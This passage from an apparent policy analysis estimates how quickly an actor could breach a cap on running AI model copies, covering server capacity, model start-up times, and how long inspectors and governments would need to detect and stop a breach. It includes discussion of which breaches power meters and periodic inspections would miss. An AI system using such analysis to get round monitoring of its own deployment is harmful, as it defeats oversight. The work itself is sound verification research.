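Models have grown since 2025, and so has the memory on each chip. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 1.6 trillion parameters, on recorded coding sessions. They ran 384 sessions at once on eight Nvidia B300 chips and 196 on eight B200s. A B300 has only 50 per cent more memory than a B200, but the B300 server had room for nearly twice as much context, about 43 million tokens against 22 million. The weights take up the same space on both servers, so all the extra memory is free for copies. These figures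 imply that the weights and other fixed overhead used a little under half of the B200 server's memory.

NVIDIA reported results for the same model on Artificial Analysis' benchmark. Its GB300 racks supported 57.5 agents per chip and the older H200 supported 1.4. These are the results for eight chips:

| Chips | Typical context | Agents or sessions per eight chips |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 27,000 tokens | 11 |
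| B200 | 88,000 tokens | 196 |
| B300 | 88,000 tokens | 384 |
| GB300, in a 72-chip rack | 27,000 tokens | 460 |

The H200 result is probably too low. NVIDIA tuned the configuration for the GB300, but Artificial Analysis set up the H200 test itself and warns that the H200 may have more room for improvement. Quilici and colleagues also found that the H200 falls behind under heavy load because it has too little memory. Their session counts may be too high for a breakout calculation. They loaded the servers heavily, so some sessions may have run slower than 20 tokens a second, and a session waiting for a tool produces no tokens.

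Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6 cover a similar range. At Epoch's minimum speed of 35 tokens a second, its totals work out to about 1,300 copies per eight chips with inputs of 8,000 tokens, about 400 with 25,000 tokens, and 34 with 128,000.

The example's 100 copies per server is therefore a reasonable round number for long-running agents, but the real figure could easily be several times higher or lower. It would be lower for the largest models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, doesn't fit on one B200 server, and Quilici and colleagues think Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models are of similar size. An actor whose best model is that large would have to join servers together, as DeepSeek did in 2025.

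The actor can also change the number of copies by choosing different work. Shorter tasks and slower copies would let the same 1,000 servers run several hundred thousand copies. An inspector should therefore calculate copies per server for the dangerous project, because the actor's ordinary work may need much more or much less memory.

### Counting the chips that could switch

The next step is to count servers, including any that could stop other work and run copies.

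A leading AI company uses many of its chips to develop new models. In its study of digital workers, Epoch AI estimated that about 44 per cent of OpenAI's computing power went to running models, leaving more than half for training and experiments. Chips used for development can usually run models too. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, or 256 servers, according to Zhao and colleagues. At 410 users per server, that cluster could have served about 105,000 users at once.

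DeepSeek ran its models on as many as 278 servers during the busy daytime hours and moved some of them to research and training each night. It used 227 servers on average to run its models, so about 51 of the peak-hour servers (some 410 chips) were free for other work on average. DeepSeek did this to save money, but the same arrangement would let an actor switch servers from training to running copies as part of its normal routine.

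Chips that serve customers also have spare capacity. Requests arrive in bursts, and companies that promise quick replies keep enough chips for the busiest moments, according to *Valve* (2026), a paper on sharing chips between urgent and deferrable work. *ModelLess* (2026) reports that operators often give each product its own chips, so a chip waiting for one product's customers can't take on a queued job from another. Software that pools the chips would let the actor run extra copies in quiet moments while still serving its customers, but the actor would have to turn customers away to use the chips fully.

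Measurements confirm that many chips have unused memory. *Harvest* (2026) cites two weeks of data from a major cloud provider, where chips used only for running models had an average of 43 per cent of their memory in use and a median of 29 per cent. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reported 42 per cent. Some clusters are much fuller. In one built for developing language models, half of the chips used more than three-quarters of their memory. Empty memory doesn't translate directly into room for more copies, because the chip may already be busy with arithmetic or hold the weights of a different model.

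Some idle chips would also be hard to use. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) reports that Alibaba had many idle chips, but that they were scattered across machines, lacked ordinary processors to go with them or had poor network connections. Users had reserved others. An owner in a hurry can cancel reservations, but a large model still needs groups of chips with fast links between them. New chips may not be working yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes that they start operating one or two quarters after delivery. It is right to leave them out of the count for a week-long breakout, but the count for a slower one could include them.

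Analysts often convert a stock with several types of chip into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* bases the conversion on how many 8-bit operations a chip can do per second. By that measure, Nvidia's H20 is worth only 0.15 of an H100. Yet in LMSYS's tests, a server with eight H20s produced 5,700 tokens a second, about a quarter of the H100 server's output, even though the H20 server's inputs were twice as long. The H20 does better than its rating because producing tokens depends heavily on memory. An inspector who relied on H100-equivalents would therefore underestimate how many copies a stock of H20s could run. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

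### The formula for spare capacity

With the number of usable servers and the copies each can run, the calculation is short:

Spare capacity = (usable servers × copies per server) − copies the cap allows

In the example, this comes to 90,000 copies. If the stock includes several types of server, the analyst multiplies the number of servers of each type by the number of copies one such server can run, adds the results, and then subtracts the cap.

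The factor by which a breach multiplies the copies depends only on the share of capacity that the cap leaves unused:

Increase in copies = total capacity ÷ copies the cap allows = 1 ÷ (1 − unused share)

The cap in the example leaves 90 per cent of capacity unused, so the number of copies could rise tenfold (1 ÷ 0.1). With half of capacity unused, the number could only double, while with 99 per cent unused it could rise a hundredfold. The formula assumes that the actor was running as many copies as the cap permitted.

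An inspector who looked only for idle machines could miss most of the extra copies the actor could run. Suppose 100 of the actor's servers run the permitted copies, 300 are idle, 400 are training a new model and 200 run a customer service that the cap exempts. The actor could go from 10,000 copies to 40,000 by using the idle servers alone, and to 80,000 by adding the training servers. To reach 100,000, it would also have to cut off its customers.

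Errors in the number of copies per server matter just as much. At the H200 result of 11 copies per server, the actor's whole stock could run 11,000 copies, only 10% more than a cap of 10,000. At the GB300 result of 460, it could run 460,000, or 46 times the cap. A regulator that set the cap at 10,000 without knowing the hardware and the model would not know how far the actor could exceed it. Setting the cap as a percentage of the actor's capacity would keep that ratio constant, but the permitted number of copies would then grow with every new server.

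Running ten times as many copies produces ten times as much work only if each copy runs as fast as before. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* treats speed per agent and total output as a trade-off, since a server with fewer agents can usually run each one faster. An actor that spread its 10,000 permitted copies across all 1,000 servers might run each copy at 60 tokens a second, for a total of 600,000 tokens a second. If it ran 100,000 copies at 20 tokens a second each, the total would be 2 million. Breaching the cap would then increase output to a little over three times its previous level, because the actor was already legally using much of its spare hardware to make the permitted copies faster.

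## Working out how quickly idle chips can start running copies

The argument against count caps depends on how quickly an actor can start running copies on spare chips. If it takes only hours, the actor in the example could go from 10,000 copies to 100,000 in a working day. Measurements from 2026 suggest that a competent operator would need less than an hour if the servers are already switched on. Servers in a warehouse could take months or years.

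Most of the evidence comes from cloud computing. Cloud companies offer more models than they can keep loaded, so they start many only when a customer sends a request, and the customer has to wait. Engineers call this a cold start. They have spent years trying to shorten it and have timed each part of it.

### The steps from decision to working copies

An actor with spare servers has to go through five steps:

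| Step | What sets its length |
|---|---|
| Free the servers or power them up | Time to stop the current job, or to boot |
| Fetch the weights | File size ÷ speed of the network or disk |
| Load the weights into chip memory | Data per chip ÷ speed of the link to the chip |
| Warm up the software | Model size, and whether the actor has saved the results of an earlier start |
| Assign tasks | Number of copies ÷ tasks sent out per second |

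Suppose the actor's best model is the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights take up 805 GB on disk (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *FlashBoot*). Transferring the weights takes just over a minute over a 100-gigabit-per-second (12.5 GB/s) network link, or 1.8 hours at 1 gigabit per second.

Sending the file to 900 servers is harder. If each server fetched it in turn from one store with a 100-gigabit link, the last would have it after 16 hours. *BLITZSCALE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this queue by having each server pass the weights on as they arrive. The total time then hardly depends on the number of servers, and the actor needs only one stored copy of the weights to start.

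The weights then have to move from each server's ordinary memory into its AI chips. Zhu and colleagues tested V4 Pro on servers with four Nvidia GB300 chips. Each chip needed 217 GB, partly because some of the weights have to be on every chip, and the link to the chip carried 185 GB a second:

Loading time = 217 GB ÷ 185 GB per second ≈ 1.2 seconds

Common loading programs took 45 to 67 seconds to load the model because they move it as tens of thousands of separate pieces. FlashBoot keeps the model in one continuous block. It can also copy the weights from chips that already hold them to other servers in the same rack. This took 0.32 seconds in the team's tests, compared with 87 seconds for the standard method.

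Preparing the software often takes longer than loading the weights. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, timed six small models on servers that had never run them. One with 7 billion parameters took 74 seconds to start, of which loading the weights took only 7. Compiling the model into instructions suited to the chip took 24 seconds, working out how much memory was left for the copies' own work took 13, and starting the serving program took about 25. Much of this work gives the same result on every server, so the first server can share its results with the rest.

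Larger models can take much longer to warm up. *Foundry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 235-billion-parameter model took 650 seconds to prepare on eight H200 chips, not counting the time to load its weights. Most of that time went to recording sequences of chip operations that the server can later replay quickly. With recordings saved from an earlier start, the preparation took 3.9 seconds. An actor without saved recordings could skip the recording step and be ready in about a minute, but its copies would run more slowly.

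An actor could do much of this before it breaks the cap, because copying files to 900 servers and saving compiled code don't add any running copies.

The last step, giving the new copies their first tasks, can be very quick. *ExaServe* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports sending 27,100 short requests a second through one machine. At that rate, 90,000 new copies would all have a first task in under four seconds.

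### Measured start-up times

In 2024, researchers concentrated on loading weights onto the chips. *ServerlessLLM* (2024) reports loading models from local drives 3.6 to 8.2 times faster than the standard tools of the time. The test hardware was modest. *Enabling Efficient Serverless Inference Serving for LLM (Large Language Model)* (2024) describes one test cluster of four servers, each with four A40 chips, joined by 10-gigabit Ethernet.

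BLITZSCALE instead sent the weights over the fast network between the chips. Zhang and colleagues started six instances of a 24-billion-parameter model in 1.2 seconds on a cluster of four servers with eight A800 chips each. In *λScale*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) spread a 13-billion-parameter model across eight servers, each with one H800 chip and a 400-gigabit link, in less than a second. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, reports that a later system called FlashServe starts models 3.3 times faster than ServerlessLLM.

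These records are a poor guide to a breakout, because they involved small models and few servers. Zhang and colleagues had also written their own serving program, which avoided most of the usual warm-up. Yuan, He and colleagues (2026, *InstantInfer*) found that with ordinary software, a complete start took about 50 seconds for models below 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds at around 70 billion and 300 seconds above 400 billion. Their own system was up to 7.2 times faster.

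Other teams published these results in 2026:

| Test | Hardware | Parameters | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Two servers | 1 to 14 billion | 57–85 seconds, cut to 11–21 |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight H200 chips | 235 billion | 650 seconds, cut to 3.9 (without loading weights) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Up to nine GB300 servers | 1.6 trillion | 87 seconds, cut to 0.32 (copying weights only) |
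| Wang and colleagues | 256 servers | 8 billion | About 30 minutes |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 to 256 servers | 405 billion | 31–38 minutes |

Wang and colleagues ran the tests closest in scale to the example's 900 servers. They used Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States with six Intel AI chips in each server. They loaded 3,072 sets of weights for the 8-billion-parameter model on 256 servers, and each set could serve many running copies.

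Coordination took up most of the half hour. Every server had to look up the address of every set of weights, so doubling the number of servers roughly quadrupled the number of lookups. This stage took 154 seconds with 64 servers and 1,767 seconds with 256. An attempt with 512 servers failed because the requests overwhelmed the lookup service.

An actor with 900 servers could avoid this by dividing them into 15 groups of no more than 64 and starting the groups at the same time. A group of 64 would be ready in a little over four minutes with the small model, based on the sum of the stages that Wang and colleagues timed.

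The 405-billion-parameter model was slow to load because each server had to read about 400 GB from shared storage. This took 22 to 27 minutes whether the team used 4 servers or 256. Each server therefore read roughly 0.3 GB a second. If the servers had passed the weights to each other over 100-gigabit links, loading would have taken about half a minute.

A model the size of V4 Pro would take roughly 15 minutes to start on idle servers. This includes one minute to relay the weights, two to load them with ordinary software and eleven for a slow warm-up. These figures come from different models and chips, so the total could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Start-up time also depends on the software version. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) found more than a fourfold difference between versions of vLLM running the same model on the same type of chip.

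### How long each kind of spare server takes

All of these tests began with the servers installed and switched on. Spare servers may be in any of five states:

| State of the servers | Time until copies are working | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Busy with other work | Seconds to an hour | Stopping the current job and loading the model |
| Switched on and idle | Five minutes to an hour | Moving the weights and warming up the software |
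| Switched off in place | One to several hours | Booting, and restoring power and cooling safely |
| Unplugged in storage | Three to six months, or years without a power supply | Installation and electricity |
| Ordered but not made | A year or more | Chip production, then installation |

Busy servers can be the quickest to repurpose. If they are serving the same model to customers under an exemption from the cap, the weights are already loaded and the actor only has to change the tasks. If they are running a different model, the actor has to load the new one. *PhOSv1* (2026) discusses a shortcut, model sleeping, which keeps a paused model partly set up so that it can restart quickly, though this uses some chip memory.

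Servers that are training a model would have to stop before they could run other copies. Training programs save their progress regularly, so the actor would lose little work, and companies already routinely move chips between training and other uses. Some training already involves running copies. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks, and one group of chips often runs the attempts while another updates the weights. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes sending the new weights of a trillion-parameter model from 256 training chips to 128 inference chips in 1.3 seconds, which could take minutes with existing tools. Unless the cap already counts the copies on such inference chips, the actor could give those copies other work almost immediately.

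The time for switched-off servers is an estimate. A large server might take ten to thirty minutes to boot and check its hardware, and all 900 could do this at once if the site could power them. An operator would probably start them in batches to protect the electrical and cooling equipment, and a few would fail to start, but the whole process should take no more than a day.

Servers in storage take far longer, because someone has to install them in a building with enough power, cooling and network cabling. Epoch AI assumes that new chips start operating three to six months after delivery, and stored servers would take about as long in normal business. An actor that had kept racks, cables and a power supply ready could probably install its servers in weeks.

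The wait can be much longer when a site lacks power. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion more each following month, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), which cites internal emails seen by Business Insider. Some of its American sites couldn't power the racks, so Amazon kept them in warehouses. Amazon called storing finished racks "best business practice", but one of its teams complained that it had no clear forecast of when the racks would be installed.

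龙, in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, gives more detail from the same Business Insider investigation. The data centres had room for more racks but not enough electricity to switch them on. In West Texas, plumbers and electricians were so scarce that Amazon paid to house builders for the two or three years it took to finish a project. Microsoft has had similar trouble, and its chief executive warns in Techzine's *Satya Nadella* that it may end up with chips in its inventory that it can't plug in.

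Some hardware can avoid this wait. Anthony (2026), in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*, reports that the chip company SambaNova sells air-cooled racks that fit into existing telecoms sites and rented data-centre space. SambaNova has an obvious interest in making this sound easy, but an actor whose servers need no liquid cooling would have many more buildings to choose from.

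Chips not yet made take the longest to arrive, though good figures for production times are scarce. Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026) reported on November 30 that Amazon would start selling its own AI chip for use in other companies' data centres about a year later, and that the supply of advanced chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was the limit. This is a sales date for one product, not a manufacturing time, so "a year or more" is only a rough guide.

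A buyer may not have to wait for production. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers in late 2026. An actor that bought finished servers would only have to install them, and one that rented servers already running could start within the hour.

### What could slow the fastest starts

Electricity is the most likely obstacle for servers already in place. An eight-chip server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so 900 of them would need about 9 megawatts, plus cooling. Idle servers use much less, so if the actor had arranged only enough power for 100 busy servers and 900 idle ones, it couldn't run all 1,000 at full load, and a larger grid connection could take years. The actor could still run some of the spare servers, or all of them more slowly.

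Network limits matter most when the weights are at only a few sites. An actor that fears theft might keep its best model in one building and have spare servers in another. Sending V4 Pro between them over a 1-gigabit connection would take 1.8 hours. The second site could then spread it over its own faster network. Sending ten models of that size would take most of a day. The actor could also carry the file over on a portable drive.

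The largest models are also harder to start quickly. One set of weights may be spread across many servers, and no copy can start until all of them are ready, so one faulty server can hold up several others. *ElasticMoE* (2025) notes that one instance of DeepSeek V3 can span 32 to 320 chips, and that start-up delays grow with both model size and the number of chips.

Collecting the results can also cause delays. Wang and colleagues had no trouble when their 256 servers returned finished answers through one central machine. When the servers sent their answers a word or so at a time, that machine had to handle about 195,000 connections, and the typical answer took 5.7 seconds to arrive instead of 1.6. The AI servers were not overloaded, and sending requests straight to each of them removed the bottleneck. A breakout project would rarely need answers word by word.

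Finding useful work for 90,000 new copies may be harder than starting them. If people wrote one task for each copy, at five minutes per task, the writing would take 7,500 hours, or almost two weeks for a team of 75 working eight hours a day. An actor that planned its breakout would have the tasks ready. It could also ask its 10,000 permitted copies to write nine tasks each, though some of the tasks would probably be duplicates or have to wait for other results.

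Of these problems, only electricity would delay a well-prepared actor for long. An actor that had never practised could lose several days to failed servers and software faults, as the failure with 512 servers suggests.

### The 900 spare servers

The start-up time can now go into the breakout calculation. Take the project of 10,000 copy-years again, and suppose that the work divides perfectly among the copies and that the 10,000 permitted ones start on it on the day of the decision. The finishing time depends on where the 900 spare servers are:

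| State of all 900 servers | 100,000 copies running after | Project finished after |
|---|---|---|
| Busy, or switched on and idle | An hour or less | 5 weeks |
| Switched off in place | Several hours | 5 weeks |
| In storage, with power available at a site | 3 to 6 months | 17 to 29 weeks |
| In storage, with no power available | 2 to 3 years | 52 weeks, within the cap |
| Ordered but not made | A year or more | 52 weeks, within the cap |

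For a project of this length, it hardly matters whether the servers are on or off, because taking five hours to start instead of five minutes adds less than one per cent to the total time. It would matter much more in a case like the extra voters on polling day, where the start-up time is the whole breakout time.

Storing spare servers delays the project substantially only if most of them are in storage. Suppose 300 are idle, 300 are switched off in place and 300 are in a warehouse. The actor could have 40,000 copies running within an hour and 70,000 by the end of the day. With 70,000 copies, it would finish the project in about seven and a half weeks, before the servers in the warehouse were likely to be working. Storing a third of the spare servers would delay the project by little more than two weeks, compared with at least twelve if all 900 were stored.

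Copies can multiply within hours on servers that are installed and have enough power, whether those servers are busy, idle or switched off. An actor whose servers are in storage or whose chips are still on order needs longer, unless it can rent working servers.

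## Comparing breakout time with the time needed to detect and respond

The actor in the example can start 90,000 extra copies in about an hour if its spare servers are installed and have power. That alone doesn't make the cap useless. A limit is enforceable if others can stop a breach before it produces what the limit was meant to prevent:

Breakout time > detection time + response time

Heinonen made this comparison for Iran in his Washington Institute fact sheet. If Iran broke the deal openly, he expected inspectors to notice within two weeks at worst. The IAEA's board would need another one or two weeks to take formal action, such as referring Iran to the UN Security Council. Together these steps would take at most four weeks, much less than the one-year breakout time that American negotiators wanted.

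A hidden breach would take much longer to prove. Inspectors test samples from nuclear sites for traces of enriched uranium, and Heinonen expected the first results to take at least two months. Taking a second round of samples and getting Iran's explanations would probably add another month or more. He thought this would leave governments only three or four months to act.

Breakout time usually includes both starting the copies and finishing their project. Starting them takes an hour, far less than the four weeks needed to detect and respond to even an open breach, so the chance of responding in time depends on how long the project takes.

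*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same inequality to two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. If the country that is behind cheats, the leader has to find out and restart its own research before the cheat catches up. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months if the cheating begins at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it begins a year later and 5.7 months if it begins after two years, because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a breach would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. A cap on the number of copies has the same weakness. If the actor doubled its stock to 2,000 servers and the cap stayed at 10,000 copies, any breakout project would take half as long.

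### Measuring the harm in copy-years

The closest AI equivalent of a significant quantity is an amount of finished work. Suppose others need Heinonen's full four weeks to detect an open breach and respond:

Extra work = 90,000 copies × 28 days ÷ 365 days a year ≈ 6,900 copy-years

The 10,000 permitted copies would add about 770 copy-years. A project that needs 10,000 copy-years would then be roughly three-quarters finished and would need about eight more days. The cap passes the test in this case only if the response takes effect at once, and a referral to the Security Council would not by itself shut down any servers.

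Smaller projects leave far less time. These figures assume that all 100,000 copies work on the project and that the work divides perfectly among them:

| Work the project needs | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| None, because the copies do harm by existing | An hour or less |
| 100 copy-years | Nine to ten hours |
| 1,000 copy-years | Just under four days |
| 10,000 copy-years | A little over five weeks |
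| 100,000 copy-years | One year |

The actor can also shorten the breakout by starting the project legally. After the permitted copies had worked on it for thirteen weeks, the 10,000 copy-year project would have less than four weeks left at full speed, so a four-week delay in detecting and responding would be too long.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem gives a sense of how much can be done in 100 copy-years. The problem, which carries a $1 million prize, asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents proved that the equations can break down this way, 88 hours after the first agents started. That is about 100 agent-years of work, though the total may be lower because OpenAI moved some agents over from other problems partway through. The actor's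 90,000 extra copies could do the same amount of work in about ten hours.

Counting tokens gives a longer time. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the problem, or roughly 41 tokens a second for each of 10,000 agents. At 20 tokens a second each, the extra copies would need about 20 hours to produce as many. The run wasn't especially expensive. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars.

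The same amount of work doesn't always produce the same results. OpenAI used an internal model much more capable than any it had released, and switched to a better version partway through. The proof also relied heavily on a method that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing, according to Quanta Magazine. More than half of the tokens that OpenAI's agents produced in the whole effort went to other problems, and the company announced a solution to only one of those, a related question about fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents answered it in about 50 hours, or little more than half an agent-year.

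Nine times as many agents might not have found the Navier–Stokes proof in ten hours either, because the groups had to build on earlier results. OpenAI pooled their best ideas and shared them among the groups before one group succeeded. A dangerous project might similarly have to wait for results.

These uncertainties make it hard to decide how quickly inspectors must work. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that analysts can estimate nuclear breakout time from a country's uranium and enrichment plants, but have no mature way to predict improvements in AI, so they would struggle to choose how often to inspect. Caps on copies have the same problem. A regulator that can't tell whether developing a cyberweapon would take 100 copy-years or 10,000 doesn't know whether it has nine hours or five weeks to stop it.

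### How long detection takes

Nobody has yet policed a cap on AI copies, so any detection time is an estimate. Continuous metering should be the fastest method. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes power meters and network monitors that operators could add to existing hardware. These devices would send readings to inspectors and reveal any tampering. If the 900 spare servers had been idle, starting them would raise the site's power use several-fold, to about 10 megawatts, and a meter would register the change within minutes.

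If the servers had been busy, a power meter might show almost no change, because a server that switches from training a model to running copies still draws a lot of power. Its network traffic would probably change, and a monitor might pick that up, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that such devices can't reveal what the chips are calculating. A breach would be hardest to detect with meters on servers that had been running the same model for exempt customers, because only the tasks would change.

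To catch that, inspectors would have to check the work itself. In one enforcement method surveyed in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), inspectors rerun work that the actor has declared and see whether the results match. This might take from a few hours to a few days. The actor would have to keep complete records of what its chips did, and the inspectors would need access to the model.

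Detection also requires confidence that a breach has happened, which an alarm alone doesn't provide. A sudden rise in power use might come from a new training run or a faulty meter. Inspectors already at the site could probably find the cause the same day, while inspectors who first had to negotiate a visit might need weeks. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, therefore argues for a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity. He writes that a monitoring system provides "information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden training run only after someone has finished and copied the model.

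Periodic inspection is slower. If inspectors come once a month, an actor that starts the day after they leave has about 30 days, enough for the extra copies to do 7,400 copy-years of work. Cameras can fill some of the gap between visits. They would show workers installing servers from a warehouse, but not an installed server changing tasks. The *Summary* (2026) by MIRI, an American institute that studies AI risk, treats inspections and cameras as low-tech methods that need physical access to data centres.

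Unannounced visits stop the actor from choosing a safe month to cheat, and they may deter a breach even when they are too rare to stop most breaches. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery makes cheating no more attractive than complying. If the same payoffs applied to the 10,000 copy-year project and the response were immediate, random visits about once every three months would be enough. A 100 copy-year project would need about one visit a day. But an actor that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, so such deterrence offers little reassurance if a single success would be a catastrophe.

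Outside intelligence has no predictable detection time. A whistleblower might report a breach on the first day, but the report's recipients would still have to check it. Without a whistleblower, the search could take months or fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests interviews, spies and analysis of power grids, and estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, the actor's 8,000 chips would draw a little over 10 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, that is about the power draw of the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find.

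Finding an undeclared site is a separate problem from noticing a breach at a known one, where the building may look the same before and after. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with company announcements and finds that the two don't always match. Satellites are therefore useful for checking how fast an actor is building, but they can't show how many copies are running inside.

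### How long a response takes

Cutting the power is the fastest way to stop copies running on an actor's own servers. It could take minutes if someone at the site has the authority, or hours if a court or minister has to approve. Koopmanschap and Barten propose moving all AI chips into monitored facilities, where the operator could switch everything off from a single point as a last resort. In the example, though, the operator might be the actor that broke the cap, so someone else would have to control the switch. Using it would also stop the actor's lawful work.

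Cutting grid power may not be enough, because some data centres generate their own electricity. The Atlantic's *Inside the Dirty, Dystopian World of AI Data Centers* (2026) is about Memphis, where xAI has allegedly used methane turbines without permits to power its Colossus supercomputer. An agreement that relied on power cuts would also need to cover generators and batteries.

If the actor rents its chips, the cloud company could close the actor's account within minutes of deciding to. The company would first have to know who the customer was and how many copies it was running, perhaps across several accounts. It would also have to be willing to lose the business, or have a legal duty to act. The actor in the example owns its servers, so no cloud company could cut it off this way.

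Sanctions are far slower, because governments might take weeks to agree on them and the sanctions might take months to do enough economic damage to change the actor's mind. Daley suggests agreeing on a scale of penalties in advance, such as tougher inspections or the loss of market access. This would shorten the debate, but the actor could still finish a five-week project before the penalties hurt.

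A rival could also respond by running more copies of its own. With spare servers ready, it could do so within hours, so reserves might deter a breach. Without them, it might have to build a data centre. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. Matching the breach may offset an advantage in research or trade, but the original copies would keep running and could still design a pathogen.

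Military force could work within a day if forces were in place and leaders had already decided when to use them. Preparing an attack from scratch would probably take weeks. Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a US–China agreement, is meant to shorten this by putting each country's data centres where the other can destroy them. In the arrangement described in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, Chinese data centres in Canada would also need regular "continue" messages from the United States. Forethought still worries that taking several days to detect a breach would be too slow. The cheating country might copy its model weights and research elsewhere just before losing the data centres.

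A faster response leaves less time to check whether the alarm is false. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that exposed data centres could tempt a rival to seize or sabotage them first, or to destroy them by mistake. This is a good reason to prefer a power cut to a missile, because after a false alarm an operator can restore the power the next morning and pay for the lost work.

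### Stopping a breach within a day

Only continuous metering is dependable enough to detect a breach and leave time for a response on the same day. It could work with several kinds of response:

| Response paired with continuous metering | Likely total time | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting power | Hours | A switch outside the actor's control, and no hidden generators |
| Withdrawing cloud access | Hours | Rented chips, a provider that can count copies, and a duty to act |
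| Withholding "continue" messages | Minutes to hours | Data centres that stop without a new message |
| Matching the breach | Hours to a day | Spare servers, with power, ready to run useful work |
| Force | About a day at best | Forces in position, agreed targets and very little doubt about the evidence |

The first three would stop the copies, whereas matching would only offset their work. All five depend on using the meters to distinguish a breach from ordinary work, which is much easier if the spare servers are normally idle rather than busy. Requiring spare servers to stay switched off would speed up detection, because any activity would be suspicious.

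A response within a day allows the extra copies to do almost 250 copy-years of work. That is a small part of a 10,000 copy-year project, but more than twice the work that went into the Navier–Stokes proof. If others could stop the breach within an hour, the extra copies would do about ten copy-years of work. For copies that do harm merely by existing, even an hour could be too long.

In those cases something has to prevent the breach from starting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that agreements based only on verification would become unstable if a short, large breach could cause a catastrophe or give one side a decisive advantage before others responded. Chips that blocked forbidden work would avoid this problem, because nobody would need to detect a breach or decide how to respond. Whether such chips could withstand a determined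 government is uncertain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates for developing hardware that rival states could use to verify an agreement, and these range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

### Breakout time for more dangerous models

A September 2026 proposal for a pause in AI development, also based on the Iran deal, calls for a breakout time of two to three years. Breakout time here means how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted models to ones that could improve themselves without human help or enable biological attacks. The proposal would set the limit on permitted models low enough to keep that time above the target.

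The proposal aims for a breakout time of two to three years mainly because the estimate could be badly wrong. Each better model speeds up work on the next, so the final progress toward a dangerous model may take much less time than the same amount of progress did earlier. If an estimated three years turned out to be only one, institutions would still have time to react. The author also thinks self-improving AI is only a year or two away at the current pace, so the pause would have to extend to models that already exist. He or she suggests destroying the weights of some of them, including GPT-6.

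This breakout time differs from the one for a count cap. Reaching a more dangerous model takes research, whereas running more copies of an existing model takes only spare chips and, in most cases, enough time to finish a project. A pause could meet the three-year target and still let the actor in the example start 90,000 extra copies immediately. However, those copies could work on AI research. If they greatly sped up that research, breaching the count cap would also shorten the time to a more dangerous model.

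The proposal would let regulators permit more chips if the permitted AI is less capable. For example, a pause that permits GPT-6 and a given number of chips might have about the same breakout time as one that permits the less capable Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. This tradeoff is plausible because fewer chips mean fewer experiments and fewer copies to run them, but the two-to-one ratio is a guess.

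Gan's model assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so four times as many chips make research only twice as fast. Halving the chips would slow research by about 29 per cent, enough to offset an AI model that makes researchers up to 41 per cent more productive. In Gan's scenario, however, research goes ten times faster with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field than with AI that has only just automated machine-learning engineering, and offsetting that difference would mean cutting the chips to a hundredth of their original number.

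The square root is an assumption. If research speed were proportional to computing power, a cut to a tenth would be enough. But neither calculation accounts for the better model's head start, which leaves less research to do before reaching a dangerous model. Cutting the chips may also fail to make up for a difference in ability. With ten servers instead of 1,000, the actor could still run 1,000 copies of the better model, and those might finish a project that no number of copies of the weaker model could.

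## What reserves of nuclear warheads show about capping only active units

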